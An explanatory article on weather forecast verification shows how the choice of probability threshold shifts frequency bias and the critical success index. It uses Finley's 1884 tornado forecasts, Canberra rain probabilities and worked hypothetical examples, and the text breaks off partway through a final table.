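# Frequency bias and the critical success index: how the choice of probability threshold trades over-warning against skill scores

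## Yes-or-no forecasts and how they are scored

Meteorologists use frequency bias and the critical success index (CSI) to check yes-or-no forecasts, such as warnings of heavy rain, against the weather that followed. Frequency bias is the number of times forecasters predicted an event divided by the number of times it happened, so a value of 2 means they predicted it twice as often as it happened. CSI is the number of times they predicted the event and it happened, divided by the number of times they predicted it, it happened, or both.

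Many forecasts begin as probabilities. A forecasting system may give a 20% chance of more than 30 mm of rain in the next six hours, and the weather service then has to decide whether 20% is enough for a warning. The lower the probability threshold for warning, the more downpours the service catches and the more false alarms it produces. The threshold affects both the frequency bias and the critical success index, and the best choice for one is usually not the best for the other.

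### From a probability to a yes or a no

Yes-or-no forecasts involve two thresholds. The event threshold defines what counts as the event, for example 30 mm of rain in six hours. The probability threshold is the percentage chance of the event at which the forecast becomes a yes. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, call them the "target threshold" and the "decision threshold". They note that users rather than forecasters typically impose the event threshold, such as the rainfall that triggers a flood warning or the wind speed at which a building site stops work.

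Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, convert probability forecasts to yes-or-no forecasts by picking a probability threshold and counting every forecast at or above it as a yes and every forecast below it as a no. Suppose a system gives probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 70% on five days. The same forecasts produce two yeses with a threshold of 30% and four with a threshold of 10%.

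Moving the event threshold changes the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the event occurs. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, used 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals from Eskdalemuir in Scotland. About one in ten exceeded 5 mm, so the event "more than 5 mm in six hours" had a base rate of about 0.1. Any higher event threshold would have had a lower base rate. Moving the probability threshold doesn't change the base rate, which for a given event depends only on the weather.

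Warning products often have probability thresholds built into their wording. In the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's thunderstorm outlooks, as Loveday and colleagues describe them, "possible" means a chance of at least 9.5% and "likely" a chance of at least 29.5%. An emergency manager who acts on "possible" is in effect using the 9.5% threshold. Nichols argued in 1890 that the threshold should depend on the stakes, with more important events needing a smaller probability to justify predicting them (cited in Murphy's *The Finley Affair*, 1996).

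### The two-by-two table

A yes-or-no forecast has four possible outcomes. A hit is a yes forecast followed by the event, a false alarm is a yes forecast with no event, a miss is a no forecast followed by the event, and a correct negative is a no forecast with no event. The letters a, b, c and d stand for the counts of these outcomes, in that order.

The standard worked example, also the oldest, comes from Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. He issued experimental forecasts twice a day between March and May 1884 of whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy pools Finley's results as follows.

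| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (a, hits) | 72 (b, false alarms) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (c, misses) | 2,680 (d, correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

All the basic measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (a+c)/(a+b+c+d) | 51/2,803 = 0.018 |
| Hit rate, or probability of detection | a/(a+c) | 28/51 = 0.549 |
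| False alarm ratio | b/(a+b) | 72/100 = 0.72 |
| Success ratio (1 minus the false alarm ratio) | a/(a+b) | 28/100 = 0.28 |
| Frequency bias | (a+b)/(a+c) | 100/51 = 1.96 |
| CSI, or threat score | a/(a+b+c) | 28/123 = 0.228 |

Finley correctly forecast slightly more than half of the tornadoes, but 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms. He forecast tornadoes almost twice as often as observers reported them. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, thinks this excess was probably due more to the sparse observing network than to Finley's method, since a correct forecast counts as a false alarm if nobody reports the tornado.

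The false alarm *rate* is easily confused with the false alarm *ratio* because both are abbreviated FAR. The rate is b/(b+d), the share of non-events for which the forecast was yes. For Finley's forecasts, the rate is 0.026 and the ratio is 0.72.

A forecaster can easily improve either the hit rate or the false alarm ratio by letting the other get worse. *Common Verification Methods*, a manual on the website of the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research, likens a forecaster who raises the hit rate by issuing more yes forecasts to a rifleman who switches to a shotgun. A forecaster who says yes only in the surest cases can lower the false alarm ratio just as easily, but will miss more events.

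Frequency bias does not measure whether the yes forecasts fell on the right days. Stephenson points out that Finley could have removed his bias by tossing a coin for each tornado forecast and keeping the forecast only on heads. He would then have had about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. His frequency bias would have been 1, the ideal value, but his hit rate would have halved and his CSI would have dropped from 0.228 to 0.16.

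### Why CSI leaves out the correct negatives

Finley instead reported the percentage of all forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6% over the whole period. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, with no study of the weather. Never forecasting a tornado would have turned Finley's 28 hits into misses but his 72 false alarms into correct negatives, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts.

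The 2,680 correct negatives far outnumber the other cases in the table, so they largely determine the percentage correct. CSI avoids this problem because its formula does not include d. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado gets a CSI of zero. If Finley had added 10,000 quiet winter cases and correctly forecast "no tornado" in each, his percentage correct would have risen to 99.3%, but his CSI would have stayed at 0.228.

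Sometimes d, the number of correct negatives, is unknown. Glahn (2005) notes that this is true of tornado warnings. Forecasters can warn any area at risk at any hour, so there is no natural list of the occasions when they were right not to warn. CSI can still be calculated because its formula does not include d.

Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, object to the omission of d. They argue that CSI makes no allowance for hits that occur by chance, so the same score can be better than chance in one setting and worse than chance in another. They also think that d can usually be counted for rare and severe events. They prefer the Peirce skill score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.523 for Finley's forecasts.

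CSI does reward lucky hits, which matters most for common events. If an event occurs half the time, random yes forecasts issued half the time earn a CSI of 0.33. Luck matters little for tornadoes, because random forecasts with Finley's totals would have scored about two hits and a CSI near 0.01. The Peirce score has its own weakness in judging over-warning. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* notes that it tends toward the hit rate when correct negatives dominate the table. All 72 of Finley's false alarms together lowered his score by only 0.026. CSI is more informative about over-warning because it counts a false alarm as much as a miss.

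Gilbert invented CSI in the same 1884 reply, calling it the "ratio of verification". He was immediately dissatisfied with it because its value depends on how common the event is. The same formula gives 0.966 for Finley's "no tornado" forecasts. He therefore proposed a second score that subtracts the hits expected by chance, which meteorologists now call the equitable threat score or Gilbert skill score. Later workers forgot the original and reinvented it at least twice. According to Murphy, Palmer and Allen arrived at it in 1949 as the threat score, because in most of their precipitation cases rain was neither forecast nor observed, and Donaldson and colleagues named it the critical success index in 1975 for severe weather. Schaefer (1990) renewed Gilbert's complaint at a time when the US National Weather Service used a form of CSI to indicate the value of its warnings, showing that the score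 penalises forecasters who work where the event is rare. CSI values for different event thresholds or climates are therefore not directly comparable.

### Two identities and the performance diagram

Frequency bias and CSI both follow from the hit rate and the success ratio. Dividing a/(a+c) by a/(a+b) cancels the hits and leaves (a+b)/(a+c), so

frequency bias = hit rate / success ratio.

For CSI it helps to turn the fraction upside down. 1/CSI is (a+b+c)/a, which equals (a+b)/a plus (a+c)/a, minus 1 because the hits have now entered twice. Hence

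1/CSI = 1/(hit rate) + 1/(success ratio) − 1.

Finley's numbers give 1/0.549 + 1/0.28 − 1 = 4.39, and 1/4.39 is 0.228 again. The formula is symmetric in hit rate and success ratio, so swapping their values leaves CSI unchanged but turns the frequency bias into its reciprocal.

These identities allow four measures to be shown in one plot, the performance diagram that the meteorologist P. J. Roebber published in 2009. The horizontal axis is the success ratio and the vertical axis is the hit rate, both from 0 to 1, and each set of yes-or-no forecasts is a single point. Frequency bias is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Points on the diagonal have a bias of 1, points above it represent over-forecasting, and points below it represent under-forecasting. Points with the same CSI form a curve that runs from the top edge of the plot to the right-hand edge, as METviewer's *Performance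 Diagrams* describes. A perfect forecast is in the upper right corner. Finley's point, at 0.28 across and 0.549 up, is well above the diagonal and far from that corner.

A probability forecast gives one point for each probability threshold, and the points together trace a curve across the diagram.

The diagram is in routine use, including for AI weather models. *HRRRCast* (2025) compares an AI emulator of that name with HRRR, the conventional American model it imitates, on radar echoes from storms. HRRR over-forecast storms throughout, with a frequency bias from about 1.2 to more than 2.7 depending on the event threshold. On the diagram, it had the higher hit rate and the lower success ratio. HRRRCast's ensemble, a set of ten parallel forecasts, missed more storms but sat closer to the diagonal and had the better CSI at the two event thresholds reported. CSI values alone would not have shown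 that the two models differed in their balance of misses and false alarms.

### One CSI, many biases

CSI can hide such differences because it does not distinguish a false alarm from a miss. In this example, four forecasters face the same 100 events.

| Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Success ratio | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
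| 40 | 60 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 40 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

All four forecasters have a CSI of 0.25. The one in the top row raises no false alarms but misses three out of four events, while the one in the bottom row catches every event but three out of four of its warnings are false alarms. Few people responsible for public safety would consider these equally good warning services.

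The top and bottom rows are also the limits of the frequency bias at a given CSI, because neither the hit rate nor the success ratio can exceed 1. If the success ratio is 1, the second identity makes the hit rate equal to CSI, so the frequency bias is also CSI. If the hit rate is 1, the success ratio equals CSI and the frequency bias is 1/CSI. The frequency bias can therefore range from CSI to 1/CSI, or from 0.228 to 4.39 at Finley's CSI of 0.228. The range narrows as CSI rises, and at a CSI of 0.8 it is 0.8 to 1.25.

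The same limits also mean that frequency bias determines the highest possible CSI. With a frequency bias of 2, a forecaster's CSI cannot exceed 0.5, even with no misses.

### Calibrated probabilities and discrimination

How well a probability threshold performs depends on two separate qualities of the forecast probabilities. One is calibration, which means that the probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of heavy rain on 100 days and a 40% chance on another 100. The forecasts are calibrated if heavy rain falls on 10 days in the first group and 40 in the second.

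Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank cases where the event occurs above cases where it does not. Heavy rain fell on 50 of the 200 days, so a second forecaster who said 25% every day would also be calibrated, but would have no discrimination because days with and without heavy rain got the same forecast. A third forecaster who said 20% and 80% where the first said 10% and 40% would be badly calibrated but discriminate exactly as well as the first, because the order of the days is unchanged.

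Loveday and colleagues ran this comparison with simulated data. Their "Ideal" system issued the true probability of each event, which was always between 0 and 50%. "Under" issued half the true probability, "Over" issued twice the true probability, and "Jitter" added random noise to it. The best CSI that any probability threshold could achieve was 0.214 for Ideal, Under and Over, and 0.178 for Jitter. The highest attainable CSI reflects discrimination and is unaffected by miscalibration like that of Under and Over. This is one reason they advise against using it to rank probability forecasts overall.

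Ideal, Under and Over differ in the threshold that produces a given set of warnings. A 20% threshold on Ideal selects the same cases as a 10% threshold on Under or a 40% threshold on Over. Warning at 20% therefore means warning at a real 20% risk only when the probabilities are calibrated.

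## How frequency bias and CSI change as the probability threshold moves

If the probabilities are calibrated, a forecaster can calculate the expected hits, false alarms and misses at any probability threshold from the forecasts alone. For example, if 100 days each have a 30% chance of heavy rain, warning on all of them gives about 30 hits and 70 false alarms, while warning on none gives about 30 misses.

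### Formulas for hits, bias and CSI

Let p be the forecast probability in each case and t the probability threshold, so that every case with p at or above t gets a yes. Let n(t) be the number of yes forecasts and E the expected number of events, which is the sum of p over all cases. The expected number of hits is the sum of p over the cases forecast yes, a step that Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, use in one of their proofs. Everything else follows from it:

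- hits: a(t) = sum of p over cases with p ≥ t
- false alarms: b(t) = n(t) − a(t)
- misses: c(t) = E − a(t)
- frequency bias = n(t) / E
- CSI = a(t) / (n(t) + E − a(t))

These are expected counts. Real counts scatter around them, proportionally less as the number of cases grows.

The frequency bias cannot rise as the threshold t rises, because raising t can only remove yes forecasts and E does not depend on t. The same is true of uncalibrated probabilities, with the observed number of events in place of E.

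Lowering the threshold can raise or lower CSI because it adds both hits and false alarms. Suppose it adds m cases, each with probability q of the event. Hits rise by mq, but the denominator of CSI rises only by the new false alarms, m(1−q), because the new hits were already counted there as misses. CSI therefore rises if the odds of the event in the added cases, q/(1−q), exceed the previous CSI. Lipton and colleagues prove the same condition for F1, a score from information retrieval that always ranks sets of yes-or-no forecasts in the same order as CSI.

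As the threshold drops from 100%, the first cases forecast as "yes" have high odds of the event, so CSI rises. Each later group has lower odds, and at some point the odds usually drop below the current CSI, which starts to fall. CSI then keeps falling because each new value is a weighted average of the old CSI and the added group's odds. The new value is still above those odds, and the next group's odds are even lower. With calibrated probabilities, the expected curve therefore has a single peak, at a threshold that depends on the maximum CSI. If the event is common enough, the odds may never drop below CSI, and forecasting "yes" every time then gives the highest score.

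### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases with calibrated probabilities, 10 cases are at 90%, 20 at 70%, 40 at 50%, 100 at 30%, 230 at 10% and 600 at 1%. The expected numbers of events in these groups are 9, 14, 20, 30, 23 and 6, or 102 in all.

| Probability threshold | Yes forecasts | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 93 | 0.10 | 0.087 |
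| 0.7 | 30 | 23 | 7 | 79 | 0.29 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 43 | 27 | 59 | 0.69 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | 170 | 73 | 97 | 29 | 1.67 | 0.367 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 96 | 304 | 6 | 3.92 | 0.236 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 102 | 898 | 0 | 9.80 | 0.102 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 100 cases with odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. These odds are above the current CSI of 0.333, so CSI rises. Lowering it again adds a group with odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, far below the new CSI of 0.367, so CSI falls. A threshold between two rows gives the same warnings as the higher of the two, since no case has a probability in between.

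The highest CSI in the table comes with 67% more warnings than events. Lowering the threshold from there to 0.1 would catch 23 more events but add 207 false alarms. CSI would fall, though someone for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm might still prefer the lower threshold.

### Calibrated probabilities do not make unbiased warnings

The probabilities in this example are perfectly calibrated, yet none of the six thresholds gives a frequency bias of 1. Calibration ensures that the probabilities add up to the number of events, which is 102 here. Frequency bias is the number of warnings divided by the number of events, and each warning counts as one whether its probability was 90% or 30%.

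The bias is 1 only when false alarms equal misses. At a threshold of 0.5 there are 27 false alarms and 59 misses, and at 0.3 there are 97 and 29. To bring the bias to 1 by issuing exactly 102 warnings, the forecaster would have to warn in the 70 cases at 50% or more and in 32 of the 100 cases at 30%, chosen at random. That gives 52.6 expected hits and a CSI of about 0.347, lower than the 0.367 from warning in all 170 cases. It would also be hard to explain to the public why one day with a 30% risk got a warning and another did not.

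A frequency bias of 1 also doesn't show whether the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster picks 102 of the 1,000 days at random and gives a 100% chance of the event on those days and 0% on all others. The frequency bias is 1 at every threshold above zero, but the event occurs on only about 10 of the 102 days, so the probabilities are very badly calibrated.

Some researchers add to the confusion by using "calibration" to mean matching frequencies. Munim, Saiem and colleagues (2026), in *A Free Knob*, rescale the rain amounts in radar forecasts so that heavy rain appears about as often in the forecasts as in the observations. They call this calibration, and specify that they mean frequency bias rather than the reliability of probabilities. Their rescaling never changes which of two pixels has more rain, so it can change both the bias and the CSI without improving where the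 forecast puts the heaviest rain.

### Why a 50% threshold under-forecasts rare events

A 50% threshold forecasts the event whenever it is at least as likely as not. In the example, this gives 86 wrong forecasts out of 1,000, and no other threshold gives fewer, but it misses 59 of the 102 events.

Of those 59 events, 30 come from the group at 30%, 23 from the group at 10% and 6 from the group at 1%. "No" was the better forecast in each of the 930 cases in these groups, but the small risks add up to more events than the 27 false alarms. A rare event seldom has a probability above 50%, so most of its occurrences fall on days when the forecaster was right to think it unlikely.

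A simple model gives an idea of how large the effect is. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, treat a weather variable as the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise, both normally distributed. The event occurs when the sum exceeds a fixed value. If η² is the variance of the noise divided by that of the signal, r is the base rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is its inverse, the model implies

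frequency bias = Φ(√(1+η²) · z(r) − η · z(t)) / r.

With signal and noise of equal variance, a 50% threshold gives a bias of 0.35 for an event with a base rate of 10%. For an event with a base rate of 1%, the bias is only 0.05, or one warning for every 20 events. A bias of 1 would require a threshold of about 30% for the first event and 17% for the second. A 50% threshold is unbiased in this model only if the event happens half the time.

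### What a lower base rate and weaker discrimination do

Two variations on the 1,000 cases show how the curves move. In the first, the event is rarer, but the system separates events from non-events as well as before. Each group keeps its events and gets ten times as many non-events, which lowers the base rate from 10.2% to 1.1%. The top group goes from 9 events and 1 non-event to 9 events and 10 non-events, so its calibrated probability falls from 90% to 47%. The other groups' probabilities fall to about 19%, 9%, 4%, 1.1% and 0.1%.

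In the second variation, the base rate stays at 10.2% but discrimination is weaker. The groups keep their sizes, but the 102 events are spread more evenly across them: 5, 8, 12, 20, 23 and 34. The calibrated probabilities are now 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5.7%, all closer to the base rate except the 10% group, which was already near it. In Baggio and Muzy's model, the probabilities likewise vary less around the base rate as the noise grows.

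| Probability threshold | Bias, original | Bias, rarer event | Bias, weaker discrimination | CSI, original | CSI, rarer event | CSI, weaker discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 30% | 1.67 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.367 | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 0.19 | 1.67 | 0.367 | 0.080 | 0.198 |
| 10% | 3.92 | 0.91 | 3.92 | 0.236 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| 5% | 3.92 | 3.07 | 9.80 | 0.236 | 0.116 | 0.102 |
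| 1% | 9.80 | 30.7 | 9.80 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.102 |

When the event is rarer, a 30% threshold severely under-forecasts instead of over-forecasting, and a 50% threshold produces no warnings. At low thresholds, the bias is much higher than for the more common event, because there are many more non-events to warn about. The best CSI drops from 0.367 to 0.134 and occurs at a lower threshold.

Weaker discrimination makes the bias change more abruptly near the base rate. Fewer forecasts exceed thresholds well above the base rate, and nearly all exceed thresholds well below it. The CSI curve becomes lower and flatter, and it peaks at a threshold of 20% instead of 30%. A forecaster with no discrimination forecasts the base rate, 10.2%, every day. The bias is then 9.80 for any threshold up to 10.2% and zero above it. Lipton and colleagues prove that such a forecaster gets the best expected F1 by always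 predicting the event, however rare it is. The same holds for CSI, which then equals the base rate.

### Whether CSI always falls with the base rate

Whether a rarer event lowers CSI depends on what else stays the same. The first variation keeps the hit rate and the false alarm rate fixed for each choice of which groups receive a yes, as Mason assumed in a 1989 study of CSI. Baldwin and Kain, in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, illustrate this with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. CSI then falls from 0.57 at a base rate of 0.3 to 0.37 at a base rate of 0.1, while the frequency bias rises from 0.93 to 1.6. A rarer event leaves fewer chances for hits and slightly more non-events that can produce false alarms.

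Baldwin and Kain represent the observed and forecast rain areas as two overlapping circles on a map. If the circles are the same size and their centres are one radius apart, CSI is 0.24 whether the rain covers 3% of the map or 28%, because the circles, their overlap and the false-alarm area all shrink in proportion.

The two results rest on different assumptions about location errors. In the circle set-up, halving the width of the rain area also halves the distance by which it is misplaced. To reproduce Mason's assumption with circles, Baldwin and Kain had to keep the distance between the centres nearly constant, at roughly a tenth of the map's width. Forecasts that misplace small storms by as many kilometres as large ones are closer to Mason's case, and their CSI will fall as the event gets rarer.

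The same problem arises with medical screening tests. In *On the Dependence of the Critical Success Index (CSI) on Prevalence*, Mbizvo and Larner (2024) recalculated the CSI of a dementia test, used on 755 patients, for other base rates. With the hit rate and false alarm rate fixed, CSI rose from 0.251 at a base rate of 0.1 to 0.883 at 0.9. With the success ratio and the share of positive tests fixed instead, CSI fell as the base rate rose, because more patients had dementia but the number of correct positives stayed the same. A third calculation, with the hit rate and the share of positive tests fixed, can be ignored because it assumes more hits than positive tests and so gives impossible CSI values, as high as 4.58.

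CSI usually falls for rare weather events. *PARDIG* (2026), which describes a system for estimating rainfall from satellites, notes that CSI tends to approach zero as event frequency does, and cites this as a reason to add another index.

### Coarse ensembles

So far the forecaster has known each probability exactly, but in practice the forecast probability is often the share of ensemble members in which the event occurs. Ten members can give 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but not 15%. With N members the probabilities come in steps of 1/N, so there are only N different thresholds above zero. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of a four-member ensemble, with steps of 25%. With four members, thresholds of 3%, 10% and 25% all lead to a warning whenever at least one member has the event. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), on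 six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, treats a single deterministic forecast as an ensemble of one, which leaves no threshold to choose.

A small ensemble is also a noisy sample. Suppose each of the 1,000 original cases has four randomly drawn members, and the event occurs in each member with the true probability for that case. The expected results, with rounded counts, are as follows.

| Members with the event | Forecast probability | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | Bias if warning from here up | CSI if warning from here up |
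|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 15 | 11 | 73% | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 75% | 30 | 16 | 53% | 0.43 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 50% | 59 | 21 | 35% | 1.01 | 0.299 |
| 1 | 25% | 143 | 25 | 18% | 2.41 | 0.263 |
| 0 | 0% | 754 | 29 | 4% | 9.80 | 0.102 |

The ensemble has no flaw except its size, but its raw probabilities are not calibrated. The event follows only 18% of the forecasts of 25%, and 4% of the forecasts of 0%. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, explain this as selection. Cases in which many members have the event include a disproportionate number in which chance pushed the count up, and the reverse is true of cases with few. If one plots observed frequency against forecast probability, the fitted line for a perfectly reliable ensemble has a slope of

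variance of the true probabilities / (variance of the true probabilities + sampling variance),

where the sampling variance is the average of p(1−p)/N. For the 1,000 cases the slope is 0.65 with four members, 0.89 with 17 and 0.96 with 50, against an ideal of 1.

With four ensemble members, the nominal threshold no longer matches the real risk. A 50% threshold gives a bias of 1.01, compared with 0.69 for exact probabilities, because two members out of four correspond to a real risk of only 35%. The forecaster can correct the labels by replacing 25% with 18%, 50% with 35% and so on, but this adds no new thresholds and leaves the best CSI at 0.299, well short of the 0.367 possible with exact probabilities. A service that wants to warn at a 10% risk still cannot do so accurately. It can either warn when at least one member forecasts the event, and miss the 29 events that no member forecasts,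 or warn every time.

Real rainfall ensembles are larger, but their raw probabilities still move in coarse steps. Bouttier and Marchal (2024), in *Measuring the value of precipitation forecasts in hi-res NWP*, use a 17-member French ensemble, whose steps are about 6%. They pool each forecast with those for neighbouring locations before applying a probability threshold, and this pooling can make the steps finer.

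The number of ensemble members needed depends on the probability threshold. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson compared idealised, perfectly reliable ensembles of 10 and 50 members. For an event that occurs half the time, going from 10 to 50 members helped all users, and adding more brought little further gain. For an event with a base rate of 5%, additional members mainly helped users who act at low probabilities. For a base rate of 1%, with most users acting at low probabilities, he found that ensembles of several hundred members could be beneficial.

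## Why CSI is highest at a low threshold, usually with over-forecasting

A forecaster gets the highest CSI by forecasting the event whenever its probability is above CSI/(1+CSI), where CSI is the best score that forecaster can reach. This threshold is never above 50%, and for rare events it is often far lower. Forecasters who follow this rule usually warn more often than the event occurs, but not always.

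### The value of one more yes

Finley's tornado record, with its CSI of 28/123, is a convenient place to derive the rule. Suppose he had one more forecast to make.

If a tornado occurs, Finley's score becomes 29/124 if he said yes and 28/124 if he said no, so yes is better by 0.0081. If no tornado occurs, a no leaves his score at 28/123, because CSI ignores correct negatives, while a yes lowers it to 28/124, a loss of 0.0018. He gains 4.4 times as much from a hit as he loses from a false alarm. Saying yes therefore raises his expected score as long as a false alarm is less than 4.4 times as likely as a hit, which means whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1/(1+4.4), or 18.5%.

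The same steps work for any record. Let D stand for a+b+c, the denominator of CSI, and let q be the probability of the event in the next case. If the event occurs, yes beats no by 1/(D+1). If it does not, yes costs a/D − a/(D+1), which equals a/(D(D+1)). Yes therefore gives the higher expected CSI if

q × 1/(D+1) > (1−q) × a/(D(D+1)).

Multiplying both sides by D(D+1) and dividing by D(1−q) leaves q/(1−q) > a/D. The right-hand side is CSI, so this is the odds condition that also decides whether lowering the threshold pays. Solved for q, it becomes

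q > CSI/(1+CSI) = a/(2a+b+c).

Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, credit this rule to a 1989 paper by the Australian meteorologist Ian Mason. He had written in 1979 about turning probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts.

The table gives the threshold for several values of the best attainable CSI. The last column is 1/CSI, the number of extra false alarms that would cancel the gain in CSI from one extra hit.

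| Best CSI | Best probability threshold | False alarms per extra hit at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 41.2% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |

CSI cannot exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it cannot exceed 50%. A forecaster whose score is below 1 should also forecast "yes" for some events that will probably not happen.

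### Finding the threshold in practice

In the 1,000 hypothetical cases with calibrated probabilities, the highest CSI was 0.367, so the rule gives a threshold of 0.367/1.367, or 26.8%. This threshold includes the cases at 30% and excludes those at 10%, which is the choice that produced the CSI of 0.367.

The rule is circular, because the forecaster needs the best CSI to find the threshold that produces it. The forecaster can get around this by applying the rule repeatedly. A starting threshold of 50% gives a CSI of 0.333, for which the rule gives a new threshold of 25%. That threshold adds warnings for the cases at 30% and raises CSI to 0.367, for which the rule gives 26.8%. No case has a probability between 25% and 26.8%, so the warnings stay the same and the search ends.

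The rule applies to the real risk, which may differ from the forecast probability. Three of the systems simulated by Loveday and colleagues had a best CSI of 0.214, for which the rule gives a threshold of about 18% real risk. This corresponds to a forecast probability of about 18% in the calibrated system, 9% in the system that halved every probability, and 35% in the one that doubled them.

Real forecasts behave similarly. Mason (1999), in *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, lists 364 probability forecasts of afternoon rain in Canberra, which forecasters issued at 6 a.m. between 1987 and 1995. It rained on 82 of those afternoons. Mason used the data for a different purpose, but we can also use them to calculate the frequency bias and CSI at each threshold.

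| Probability threshold | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always yes) | 82 | 282 | 0 | 4.44 | 0.225 |
| 10% | 76 | 143 | 6 | 2.67 | 0.338 |
| 20% | 63 | 79 | 19 | 1.73 | 0.391 |
| 30% | 51 | 41 | 31 | 1.12 | 0.415 |
| 40% | 35 | 24 | 47 | 0.72 | 0.330 |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 59 | 0.43 | 0.245 |

CSI peaks at a threshold of 30%, close to the rule's value of 0.415/1.415, or 29.3%. Rain followed 16 of the 33 forecasts of 30%, or 48%, which is well above 29.3%, so including them raised CSI. It followed 12 of the 50 forecasts of 20%, or 24%, which is below 29.3%, so including those lowered CSI. CSI fell only from 0.415 to 0.391, although the number of warnings rose by half.

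A Canberra forecaster who predicted rain only when its probability was at least 50% would have scored a CSI of 0.245, barely above the 0.225 from predicting rain every afternoon.

### Weaker forecasters should warn at lower risks

The best threshold depends on the forecaster's own best CSI, so two forecasters who agree on today's risk can have different best decisions. If both give a 20% chance of heavy rain, a forecaster whose best CSI is 0.4 has a threshold of 28.6% and should not warn, while one whose best CSI is 0.15 has a threshold of 13% and should warn. In the 1,000 cases, weakening the discrimination lowered the best CSI from 0.367 to 0.198 and the best threshold from 26.8% to 16.5%.

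A false alarm lowers CSI by increasing the denominator, and this reduces the score less when there are few hits in the numerator. An extra hit raises CSI by almost the same amount whatever the forecaster's current score. A forecaster with a low CSI can therefore lower the threshold and accept more false alarms with little effect on the score.

At the extreme, a forecaster with no discrimination does best by warning every day. If such a forecaster warns on a randomly chosen share w of days and the base rate is r, the expected counts give

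CSI = wr / (r + w(1−r)).

If the forecast probability equals the base rate r every day, CSI always rises with the fraction of days with warnings, w, and reaches r when w is 1. With a base rate of 10%, warning on a tenth of days gives a CSI of 0.053, warning on half of them gives 0.091 and warning every day gives 0.1. The threshold rule also leads to a warning every day, because r is always above r/(1+r).

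A forecaster who knew only how often tornadoes occur would have got the highest CSI on Finley's 2,803 occasions, 0.018, by forecasting a tornado every time. CSI removes the incentive never to forecast a tornado, but it gives a forecaster without skill an incentive to always forecast one. A skilled forecaster has no reason to do this, since Finley's own forecasts scored 0.228.

Lead time has a similar effect. Forecasts for several days ahead usually have less skill than forecasts for tomorrow, so their best CSI is lower and the rule for maximising CSI gives them a lower threshold. Taggart and colleagues consider this the wrong way round for a public warning service, which they think has good reasons to require more confidence when it warns earlier than its standard lead time.

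The threshold a/(2a+b+c) can also change during a season if a, b and c are the forecaster's hits, false alarms and misses so far. After 10 hits, 5 false alarms and 5 misses, the threshold for the next forecast is 10/30, or 33%. After 12 hits, 20 false alarms and 15 misses, it is 12/59, or 20%. A 25% risk would get no warning early in the season but would get one later, although nothing has changed for the people at risk. A forecaster with no hits yet has a threshold of zero, and so scores best by forecasting yes for any chance of the event, however small. Loveday and colleagues also object to CSI because the best-scoring forecast can conflict with the honest one in this way.

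### Does the best CSI always come with over-forecasting?

Meteorologists often say that CSI favours over-forecasting, usually citing Mason's 1989 paper. According to Baldwin and Kain's summary, Mason examined how CSI depends on the base rate and the probability threshold, and found that CSI was highest at frequency biases above 1. The Canberra forecasts fit this, with a bias of 1.12 where CSI peaked. In the original 1,000 cases, the bias at the peak was 1.67.

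However, a threshold below 50% does not guarantee a bias above 1. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 of 100 events a probability of 100%, and the other 50 occur among 5,000 cases given a 1% probability each. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

| Cases forecast yes | Yes forecasts | Hits | Frequency bias | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the certain ones | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
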